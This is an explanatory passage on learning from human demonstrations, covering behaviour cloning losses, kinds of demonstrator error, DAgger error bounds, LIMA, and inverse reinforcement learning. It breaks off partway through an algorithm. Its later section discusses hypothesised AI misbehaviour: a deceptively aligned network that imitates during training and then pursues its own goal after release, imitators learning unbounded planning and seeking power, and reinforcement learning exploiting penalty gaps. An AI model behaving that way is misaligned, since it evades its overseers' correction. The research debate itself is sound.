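# Treating human demonstrations as fallible evidence instead of ground truth

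## What a demonstration is and how it can be wrong

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, means training an AI system on recordings of people doing a task. In robotics the recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm with a game controller, a headset or a phone while a computer logs the camera images and the arm's movements. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, people write example answers to requests. Each recording or written answer is a demonstration, and the person who produced it is the demonstrator.

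People demonstrating a task drop things, hesitate, misread the request and fall into habits, and the recordings include all of this. How much it matters depends on what the developer uses the demonstration for. The two examples used here are a robot arm placing a cup on a shelf and a language model summarising a news article.

### The basic training methods

A policy is the learned rule that gives a system's next action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For the cup, the state is the camera and joint sensor readings, and the action is the next small movement. For the summary, the state is the article plus the words written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

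Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. *Imitation Learning*, a set of slides for a University of Washington robotics course, presents it as ordinary supervised learning and lists "Demonstrations of optimal behavior" as its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to language models. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on example answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explicitly equates supervised fine-tuning with behaviour cloning.

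A reward is a number for how well things went, say 1 if the cup is standing on the shelf at the end and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own attempts so that it gets higher rewards. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the set temperature, and gradually learns a sensible rule without any demonstrations.

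No such simple test exists for a good summary, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score new attempts. People pick the better of two summaries, the network learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning uses its scores as the reward. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, tuning against a learned judge teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program, such as a unit test, teaches judgement.

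### Target or evidence

A demonstration is a target when success in training means matching it, but it is evidence when a stated goal, a judge, or an outcome such as a cup falling over can override it.

In supervised fine-tuning the word "target" has an exact sense. As *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) sets out, the standard method puts probability 1 on the token the demonstrator wrote and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. The training loss, the number that training pushes down, is

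loss = −Σ log π(demonstrated token | text so far),

where π is the probability that the policy gives. Suppose the person writing the summary types "2019" where the article has "2016", and suppose each year is a single token. A policy that gives 2016 a probability of 0.9 and 2019 a probability of 0.05 has read the article correctly, and its loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The loss reaches zero only if the policy moves all its probability to the wrong year. Other demonstrations with correct years pull in the opposite direction, and random errors can cancel in this way, but nothing in the formula marks this particular token as a mistake.

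*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls the demonstrated token the "ground-truth token" and makes the same point in terms of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average action. Supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which the advantage is 1 for every demonstrated token, so it treats every recorded action as equally good.

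*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses robot demonstrations full of imprecise grasps and repeated attempts. Annotators mark some of the moments when a demonstrator had to retry. The system uses these marks to learn a value function, which estimates how well the task is going and is sensitive to both the mistake and the recovery after it. The fumbled grasp stays in the data as an example of how execution goes wrong.

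The difference lies in how a recording is used, and the same recording can serve as a target at one stage of training and as evidence at another. A demonstration counts as wrong only when the developer wants something other than an imitation of the demonstrator, so flawed behaviour is sometimes the right target. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on inventory control, fine-tuned a language model to stand in for human managers with limited ability to calculate. The training used the full dataset because removing the managers' poor decisions would have made the model a less faithful proxy for them.

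### Six ways to go wrong

Demonstrator errors sort roughly by cause.

| Kind of error | Placing a cup | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The thumb brushes the wrong stick and the arm jerks | A wrong digit in a date |
| Hesitation and slowness | The arm hovers over the shelf | Padding while the writer works out the point |
| Limit of skill | The operator cannot set the cup down gently enough | The writer cannot condense a technical passage |
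| False belief | The operator thinks the arm reaches further than it does | The writer misunderstands the article |
| Shared habit | Nearly everyone moves the arm along one axis at a time | Nearly everyone copies the opening sentence |
| Inconsistency between people | One operator goes left round an obstacle, another right | One writer gives two lines, another two paragraphs |

Even expert demonstrations can contain execution errors. In *R^3* (2026), an expert gave a robot written instructions for pushing blocks into shapes. At one step, the instruction named the blue cube, but the robot pushed the blue moon, which happened to complete the task. In another recording, the instruction named the red moon, but the robot moved the blue one, and the expert used the next step to correct the mistake. The expert's choices were sensible both times, but the robot carried them out incorrectly, and the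 recordings include those errors.

Slowness is harder to classify. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) treats a pause as a defect. Its teleoperators were told to be efficient and keep moving, with a limit of 20 seconds on most tasks and 45 on inserting a wire. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth, quick demonstrations can teach worse. A fluent expert fitting a pen cap spent about 10% of the recording on the final alignment. Behaviour cloning weights every frame equally, so the policy got little training on the part that decides success. When operators slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes approached off-centre on purpose, alignment rose to about half the recording and the policy's success rate rose from 35% to 75%. In a controlled comparison on the group's own model, the pen-cap gain was smaller,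 from 26.7% to 46.7%, or from four successes to seven in 15 trials. Across all six tasks, that model's success rate rose from 44.4% to 56.7%. An improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain. Despite its emphasis on speed, the BusyBox team also recorded several hundred demonstrations that began from poses where earlier policies got stuck, and these were especially helpful for two of the skills.

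Some tasks are beyond the demonstrator's skill. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, asked operators to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes with two robot arms, stand a marker upright on a table, and pour wine into a glass held in a robot hand. With ordinary teleoperation, they succeeded at most once in ten attempts on each task, though they could say at once what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. The controls may limit performance as much as the person does. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that a teleoperator succeeded at a precise insertion only about 40% of the time under the default scaling, which sets how far the robot moves in response to the operator's hand. At a scaling of 2.0, the operator overshot and strayed 6.5 millimetres sideways on average, compared with 2.4 millimetres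 at 0.5.

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) gives the clearest example of false or missing beliefs. Participants with little teleoperation experience had to line up a physical marker with a virtual one, and fewer than half succeeded in their first two runs. Most failures came from stretching the arm too far or steering it into a singularity, a pose in which the arm can no longer move in some direction. Participants reported that they had been attending to collisions and speed, which were not the main dangers. Between the third and sixth trials they began to recognise the arm's limits and slowed down, and on the sixth everyone succeeded. Failures returned on the seventh, so correcting their beliefs did not make participants reliable.

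Demonstrators also differ in skill. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that novices make more errors than experts and move more slowly and less stably, and that BridgeData V2, a public collection of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, still contains poor ones. The quality of one person's demonstrations can vary too. *LOPAL* (2026) points to fatigue as well as skill, and notes that a demonstration that is good overall may still contain bad stretches.

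### Forty passers-by and an ice cream

Much research on imperfect demonstrations creates them by inserting random actions into a good policy. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, studied how untrained people demonstrate a task. They set up a small robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by. Each had up to three minutes to practise with an Xbox controller, then one attempt at picking a jar of topping from a shelf and pouring it onto an ice cream. The researchers replayed the recordings in simulation. Two robot experts labelled the behaviour, and the analysis used only the labels that a third expert confirmed. A script found the pauses.

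They sorted the non-optimal behaviour into four "sidetracks":

- Exploration: movements in several directions, often at the start, that have nothing to do with completing the task.
- Mistake: a run of the same movement that contributes nothing or does harm.
- Alignment: back-and-forth movement near an object that leaves the robot closer to it.
- Pause: at least one second with no input.

A fifth label, one-dimension control, covers the tendency to use a single button or stick at a time.

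Of the 40 people, 33 completed the task, but sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time. People averaged 14.5 sidetracks each, with a standard deviation of 10.5. This is much more than the small amount of noise usually assumed in a good demonstration, so completing the task is weak evidence that each recorded movement deserves copying.

The evidence that these errors are structured is uneven. Fang and colleagues report that 52% of explorations, 59% of mistakes and 38% of pauses fell within four seconds of a change from one phase of the task to the next, in demonstrations that lasted 84 seconds on average. They give no chance rate for comparison, but they list seven phases, which means six changes. If "within four seconds" means four seconds on either side, the windows cover up to 48 of the 84 seconds, and the figures show no clustering. If it means a window four seconds wide in total,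 the windows cover at most 24 seconds, and at least explorations and mistakes do cluster around the changes. They also found that 73% of alignments began and ended within ten centimetres of a jar or the cup, but this is to be expected, because movements that align the robot with an object tend to happen near it.

The firmer finding is that demonstrators tended to move the robot in one dimension at a time. While the robot was moving, 75% of timesteps recorded a single action, although moving along two axes at once would often have been shorter. The researchers attribute this to the controller, on which each stick or button moved the arm in one dimension and combining them took more mental effort. Most demonstrators share this error and its cause, so adding demonstrators who use the same controller would only repeat it.

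These labels match the six kinds in the table only loosely, because the labels describe what the arm did and the kinds describe why. Exploration probably reflects missing beliefs about the controls. Pauses and alignments may reflect hesitation or care. A "mistake" could be a slip or a misunderstanding, and we can't tell which from a recording of the arm. The study also covers only one task and one controller.

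Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, reached a similar view of artificial noise from a different set of people. They collected 1,200 demonstrations in a project with 15 lay users who steered a robot by phone, and observed that people pursuing a goal don't err by taking random actions at random moments. Their users either struggled and finished, for example by knocking a spoon holder aside and still getting the spoon into the cup, or struggled and failed. Their method for finding bad demonstrations assumes that correct ones resemble each other while incorrect ones vary, which suits slips and fumbles. It would presumably accept the habit of moving along one axis at a time in the ice-cream recordings, and might flag the rare person who moved diagonally.

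### Whose standard the demonstrator answers to

To call a demonstration wrong is to invoke a standard, and somebody has to supply it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three answers for a neighbouring case: the annotators whose comparisons train reward models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure with a reward model described above.)

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide, and designers who disagree with an annotator can overrule them. Under evidence, annotators give the designers independent evidence, either about a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence are being irrational. Under authority, annotators have standing to settle the question because they represent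 the wider population, and Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it matches any independent truth.

The role annotators play affects how they should be selected and checked. If they extend the designers' judgement, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers and to check their work against the designers' answers. If they supply facts, their expertise matters. If they speak for a community or hold authority, removing those who disagree defeats the purpose of consulting them. Coyne places InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained to follow instructions, mainly under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they wrote the guidelines that labellers followed for both demonstrations and comparisons.

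Coyne uses "evidence" in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. A demonstration that extends the designers' judgement is still evidence in the earlier, wider sense, because the designers can overrule it.

Three things change when the scheme moves from judging to demonstrating. The largest is that a demonstration depends on the ability to make something happen as well as on a view of what should happen. A judge can go wrong only by misjudging, but a demonstrator can also judge correctly that the cup should stand upright and then tip it over. So the authority to set the goal does not make the performance correct. A representative group might have the right to decide that news summaries should lead with the victims, but a misspelt name in one of their summaries would still be a mistake.

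Demonstrations also have to be checked differently from comparisons. Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers either agree or disagree, and where a common standard exists, their agreement is some evidence of quality. Agreement is harder to measure between demonstrations, because two good summaries of one article may have hardly a sentence in common. The designers can score each demonstration, as OpenAI did with trial demonstrations by applicants for the labelling work, but that already means trusting a judge over the demonstrator.

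Demonstrations from different people are also hard to combine. A majority vote can choose between two answers, but there is no equally natural way to vote on arm movements. If half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average path runs into it.

### When the question is one of taste

Suppose the summary is accurate and the only complaint is its flat tone. Coyne discusses nearly this case, whether a model should sound excited or neutral, and holds that no objective fact decides it. Coyne recommends extension because the product belongs to its designers, perhaps with annotators adding what they know of customers' preferences. Under extension, a flat summary can be mistaken if the designers wanted a lively one.

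A demonstration can be wrong even when the designer writes it to their own taste and there is no outside standard to judge it by. A designer writing a summary may leave out a word or later change their mind. Lambert, drawing on work in development economics, separates choice (what do I want?) from preference (is X better than Y?), and the two can differ here. A designer who writes a flat summary, then reads a livelier one and likes it more, has overruled the demonstration, which was imperfect evidence of their taste. It is less clear that the second judgment should be final, since Lambert also notes that preferences drift and that the way an interface displays the options affects what people pick.

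If the designer considers the alternatives and stands by the flat tone, it is hard to say what would count as an error in tone, and the policy should copy it. Anyone with the article can still correct the date in the second sentence. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each by its own standard. This is hard to do with a demonstration because it combines all the dimensions in a single example, so a policy trained to match the summary learns from both its tone and its wrong date.

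## The case for copying demonstrations as they are

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to reproduce them, mistakes included. Nobody has to write a reward, rate an attempt or let a half-trained robot practise on real objects. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing a robot how to grasp is easy, while designing a reward that produces a good grasp can be hard. Copying also tends to need less data than reinforcement learning and to train more stably, because the policy doesn't have to explore.

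Copying also limits how often an error appears. If one demonstration in a thousand knocks the cup over, a faithful copy knocks it over about once in a thousand attempts. A mistake in a reward can spread much further. Suppose the reward counts the cup as placed whenever a camera sees it at shelf height, even if the gripper is still holding it. If holding the cup up is easier than setting it down, reinforcement learning will make holding it up the policy's normal behaviour, and a rare scoring mistake will become a common one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state that even rare differences between the reward and what the designers want can lead to very bad behaviour. So someone who favours copying can accept that people make mistakes and still prefer copying them to training on a reward that may also be wrong.

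### One loss for arms and words

The survey *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) gives the behaviour cloning loss as

L(π) = E[−log π(a | s)],

where s is a recorded situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and E is the average over all recorded pairs. With the text so far as s and the next token as a, this is the supervised fine-tuning loss from the previous section, averaged instead of summed. Pretraining on a large body of text, the stage before fine-tuning, also uses it.

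A policy minimises this loss by matching the demonstrators' frequencies. Suppose that at some point 80 of 100 people hold the cup upright and 20 tip it. A policy that holds it upright with probability p has an average loss of

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The minimum is at p = 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50. A policy that holds the cup upright 99% of the time has a loss of about 0.93, so training pushes it back towards 80%. (This assumes that the policy picks actions at random according to its probabilities. If it always takes its most probable action, it can outdo its demonstrators.)

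### The demonstrator's cost and the learner's drift

A real clone doesn't match its demonstrator perfectly, and in a task with many steps a small mismatch can grow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

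J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into.

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that each grow with T. Over T steps, the chance that the clone ever departs from the demonstrator is at most Tε. After the first departure, it may be in a situation no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, adding up to T mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone makes at most 10 extra mistakes on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that limit to 40. Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show this squared growth.

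*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates drift with a car at a yellow light. A driver who brakes usually keeps braking for several moments, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the next one almost all the time. A model trained to copy these recordings learns to repeat its previous action. If it brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes part of its input and makes further braking likely.

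J(demonstrator) includes the demonstrator's own errors. If the people who recorded the cup task broke one cup in five, those failures are counted on the right-hand side even when ε is zero, and better training doesn't reduce them. The proof doesn't assume a good demonstrator. Neither does the analysis by Foster and colleagues, in which the expert is an arbitrary policy and "not assumed to be optimal". In this literature, "expert" means whoever or whatever supplied the data.

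### What DAgger repairs

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to deal with drift. It works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The demonstrator says what they would have done in each of those situations.
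4. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

In early rounds the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant situations.

One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human demonstrator steering at fixed speed around a track that floats in space. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the demonstrations, the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from a good distance away and never demonstrated what to do when pressed against one.

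If a policy has error rate ε on the situations it gets into itself, Ross and colleagues show that its cost is at most

J(demonstrator) + uTε,

and DAgger finds a policy that comes within a constant of this. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a nudge in the wrong direction takes three steps to put right, u is about 3, and the extra cost over 100 steps at an error rate of one in a thousand is at most 0.3, compared with 10 before. If one wrong move smashes the cup, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

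DAgger doesn't change the demonstrator's own performance, J(demonstrator), because it collects labels from the same person. An operator who wrongly believes that the arm can reach the back of the shelf will give labels that overextend it, now in more situations. The labels may even be worse than the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues describe labeling as cognitively challenging, since the person has to supply controls quickly without seeing their effect.

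Robot experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) show another limit. They used HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person takes control when the robot goes wrong. When the demonstrator's actions had depended on more than the current situation, HG-DAgger didn't eliminate failures in which the robot idled or repeated itself, for example by aligning a part again and again before insertion. A person who pauses to check an alignment knows when the check is finished, but a policy given only the current image may have no way to tell. The ice-cream recordings described earlier were full of pauses and repeated alignments.

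### When the squared growth disappears

For years the bound made plain cloning look much weaker than methods that go back to the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues showed that this gap was partly a product of the analysis. For a deterministic demonstrator, meaning one who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

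J here is expected total reward, so higher is better. R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone's reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most R times that chance. Training with the logarithmic loss on n complete recordings keeps the chance small, and longer recordings don't make it larger.

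Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, and a reward of 1 if the cup ends up standing. With 95% confidence, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If every step has its own reward, the total possible reward R grows with the length of the task, so the maximum gap grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

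The result also requires that the set of candidate policies include the demonstrator's, a condition Foster and colleagues call realizability, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Under these conditions, they also prove that DAgger and similar methods can't do better in general.

Human demonstrators don't always act the same way in the same situation. When demonstrators vary and each step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, so a task twice as long can need four times as many to keep the same gap. Going back to the demonstrator doesn't remove this worst case, though the requirement is milder when demonstrators vary little or when their mistakes are easy to recover from. In the team's game and simulated-walking experiments, the gap didn't grow with task length,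 but the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about human demonstrators.

Spencer and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by distinguishing three cases. When the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, enough data makes ε vanish and plain cloning works. They found that the common benchmarks were all of this easy kind. When the learner can't, and the clone reaches some situations that never occur in the demonstrations, squared growth is unavoidable without asking the demonstrator again. In the middle case, the learner still can't represent the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every situation the clone reaches, so the developer can correct for drift using the old recordings and a simulator. This gives advocates of copying a reason to leave fumbles in the data, because a recording of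 someone slipping and recovering shows the policy how to recover.

Copying demonstrations is harder for robot arms than for text because an arm's actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such actions, the clone's error can grow exponentially with task length, even if the system being controlled is stable. It also finds that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations avoid the problem. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this growth, so the paper instead changes how people collect the data and how the policy acts. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that dividing continuous actions into bins, as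 many current robot models do, keeps the growth polynomial if the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough.

One common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives a worst-case error that grows at least as fast as (k+1)^(H/k) for a task of H steps and chunks of k actions. For 20 steps, this expression is about a million with single actions and 1,296 with chunks of five. A policy that acts on older observations gets the same reduction, so the reduction doesn't depend on chunking itself.

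These worst cases may not reflect how a typical robot behaves. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, drift significantly affected the best number of actions to carry out before looking again, but only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. A bigger factor was whether the demonstrator's actions depended on more than the current situation.

### A perfect copy of imperfect people

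Suppose that better theory and more data have removed drift completely. The task has five steps: reach, grasp, lift, move and set down. At each step 80 of the 100 demonstrations act correctly, and errors at different steps are independent. A perfect clone acts correctly with probability 0.8 at each step, so it completes all five with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The clone completes the whole task only a third of the time, but so did the demonstrators, so it has nothing left to learn by imitating them. Ten thousand more demonstrations of the same quality would make the estimate that demonstrators get 80% of steps right more precise, but the success rate would stay at 33%. To complete the task 90% of the time, the demonstrators would have to get about 98% of steps right.

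It matters whether errors at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that the same 20 people got every step wrong while the other 80 got everything right, so that 80% of the demonstrations succeed. A language model's input includes the text it has already written, so it can continue as either a careful or a careless writer would, and a perfect clone would also succeed 80% of the time. A robot policy that receives only the current image may have no way to distinguish the two kinds of demonstrator. If the earlier errors leave no visible trace, it in effect copies a new randomly chosen person at each step and succeeds 33% of the time, which is worse than its average demonstrator.

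Copying works best when the demonstrations are already good, so a developer who wants to copy has a strong reason to choose them carefully.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known case for a few good demonstrations is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests and answers. They used the standard supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

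Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment to test their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. They took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

People had already judged those examples in several ways. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the 1,000. The researchers took the highest-scoring questions, kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10, and filtered out answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, which moderators check heavily. The researchers chose 150 pieces of creative writing by hand from highly upvoted Reddit posts, because jokes and trolling often get many upvotes there.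 They wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and took the last 50 from an existing collection and lightly edited them.

LIMA also measured the effect of some of this selection by comparing a smaller model fine-tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style with the same model fine-tuned on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT, grading helpfulness from 1 to 6, scored the filtered version about half a point higher. LIMA is therefore evidence that copying can work very well after people have chosen what to copy, but it gives little support for copying demonstrations as they arrive.

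The hypothesis has held up only in part. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The models trained on a single task did far better on that task. Yet when GPT-4o compared answers to the mathematics questions, it preferred those from the LIMA-trained model, many of which were wrong. A thousand general examples may teach a model to sound helpful without teaching it to solve mathematics problems, and a judge that focuses on style can miss the difference.

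### Imitation as a safety measure

Some researchers value copying mainly because it should keep a very capable system close to human behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept extinction. A system that did both would therefore imitate people very badly and be easy to tell apart from them. Because training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain carefully how the training would fail. They want regulators to treat these systems differently from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible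 rather than as human as possible.

The fact that nobody has taken over the world is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has been able to. It doesn't show what people would do with much greater abilities. The argument rests mainly on the claim that few people would accept extinction, which doesn't depend on the historical record. "Existentially safe" is also a narrow standard, which a system could meet while lying, cutting corners and breaking cups as often as people do.

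### When the copy can't match the original

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants the appeal of a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do," but argues that this guarantee fails when the machine can't do exactly what the person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time, and the rest of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot then imitates the person best by making the pile collapse every time, because the person never stacks the blocks that slowly.

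The same result holds when the behaviour cloning loss is applied to whole outcomes. The designer wants a slow success, but no demonstration contains one. Any probability the policy assigns to a slow success leaves less for the outcomes that do occur in the demonstrations, which raises the loss. Imitation therefore rules out the outcome the designer wants.

One reply Christiano considers is to have the person operate the robot by remote control, so that their actions have the same format as the robot's. Another is to have a person who isn't good enough at the task demonstrate with help from another AI system. Remote control, or teleoperation, is already in use and removes many of the physical differences between demonstrator and learner, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy can see as well or react as fast as the operator. The block-stacking robot fails the realizability condition, so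 the theorem of Foster and colleagues doesn't cover it.

How much this matters depends on how closely the model can copy the demonstrator. A language model can produce any token that a person can type, so its mismatch with the demonstrator is in knowledge and reasoning. A developer may be able to reduce that mismatch with a larger model. Christiano's fallback is to maximise either a goal inferred from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning or a rater's score. That gives up the simplicity that made copying attractive, and Christiano still thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation.

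### Imitating someone who plans

In a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger raised a different objection. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions well should learn something like planning, but not exactly the human version. If a person plans only a few weeks ahead, for example, the model might learn to plan without that limit. It could then pursue aims nobody intended, and seek power or resources to achieve them. Krueger was unsure how serious this is, because small errors in the imitation may be harmless and developers might restrict the model so that it can't plan.

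In a comment on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader argued that a second system trained to tell humans from imitators would detect an imitator that seized control of a laboratory, because the person being imitated would never do that. Krueger replied that such near-perfect imitation isn't realistic in the coming decades, and that a learner biased towards simple explanations will favour a planning process over something like a long table of responses.

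Cohen and Hutter accept that "achieve X optimally" can be a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", but they reply that it doesn't fit the data. Even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result. A model that predicted human planning in most contexts and unlimited planning in a few would be more complicated, and a system capable enough to be dangerous should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning.

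This argument is convincing for a learner that has seen enough data and found the best explanation of it, but less so for a network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits people put on their plans. The data may also contain little evidence of limits that people never had the chance to exceed. Krueger's objection therefore remains a concern for real systems, which imitate people imperfectly.

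Cohen and Hutter also answer a version of the "deceptive alignment" argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this version, part of the network has its own goal. It imitates people well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues the goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in training would lead this part to believe that it lives in a lasting world where its choices during training affect what it can do after release. They add that during training it would do nothing useful except approve the output of another part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that this last argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

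The points above apply to systems that only imitate, but developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for moving too far from the imitative model they started with. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that this penalty is unreliable. Limited data can't rule out that a person would take some strange action, so an imitator gives such actions a little probability, and reinforcement learning can exploit them while incurring only a small penalty.

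The paper's remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already analysed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to consult the demonstrator, less and less often as it learns. They prove that events which would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. That could rule out catastrophes no demonstrator would cause, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that demonstrators make 20% of the time.

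## Inferring the goal behind an imperfect demonstration

A person who breaks one cup in five while putting them away is still trying to get every cup onto the shelf. A system that inferred this goal could pursue it more reliably than the person does, and in kitchens that no demonstration covers. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer such goals by looking for a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. The developer can then train a policy on that reward.

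To infer a reward from behaviour, the designer has to assume something about how people's goals lead to their actions. This assumption, called a behavioural model, determines which movements in a recording count as mistakes, so the method is only as good as the model.

### Trusting the demonstrator

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starting from "observed, optimal behavior". The designer takes the demonstrator's policy and finds every reward under which no other policy would score higher. Many rewards always fit, so the designer has to choose one. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the demonstrator's policy scores much higher than the alternatives.

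If we assume the demonstrator is optimal, nothing in the recording can be a mistake. When an operator hovers over a shelf for three seconds, the inferred reward has to make hovering worthwhile. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats an objection from 2010 that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, even though real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

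Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for less. They could both drive on a highway, but doubted that they could say exactly how much weight a good driver gives to following distance, speed or staying in the middle lane. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists features of the situation s, such as whether the car has just hit something, and w lists the unknown weights. For any policy π, μ(π) is the total amount of each feature that the policy collects on average, with later moments counting for less. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). The algorithm works as follows:

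1. Pick a random policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If even that margin is within a small tolerance ε, stop.
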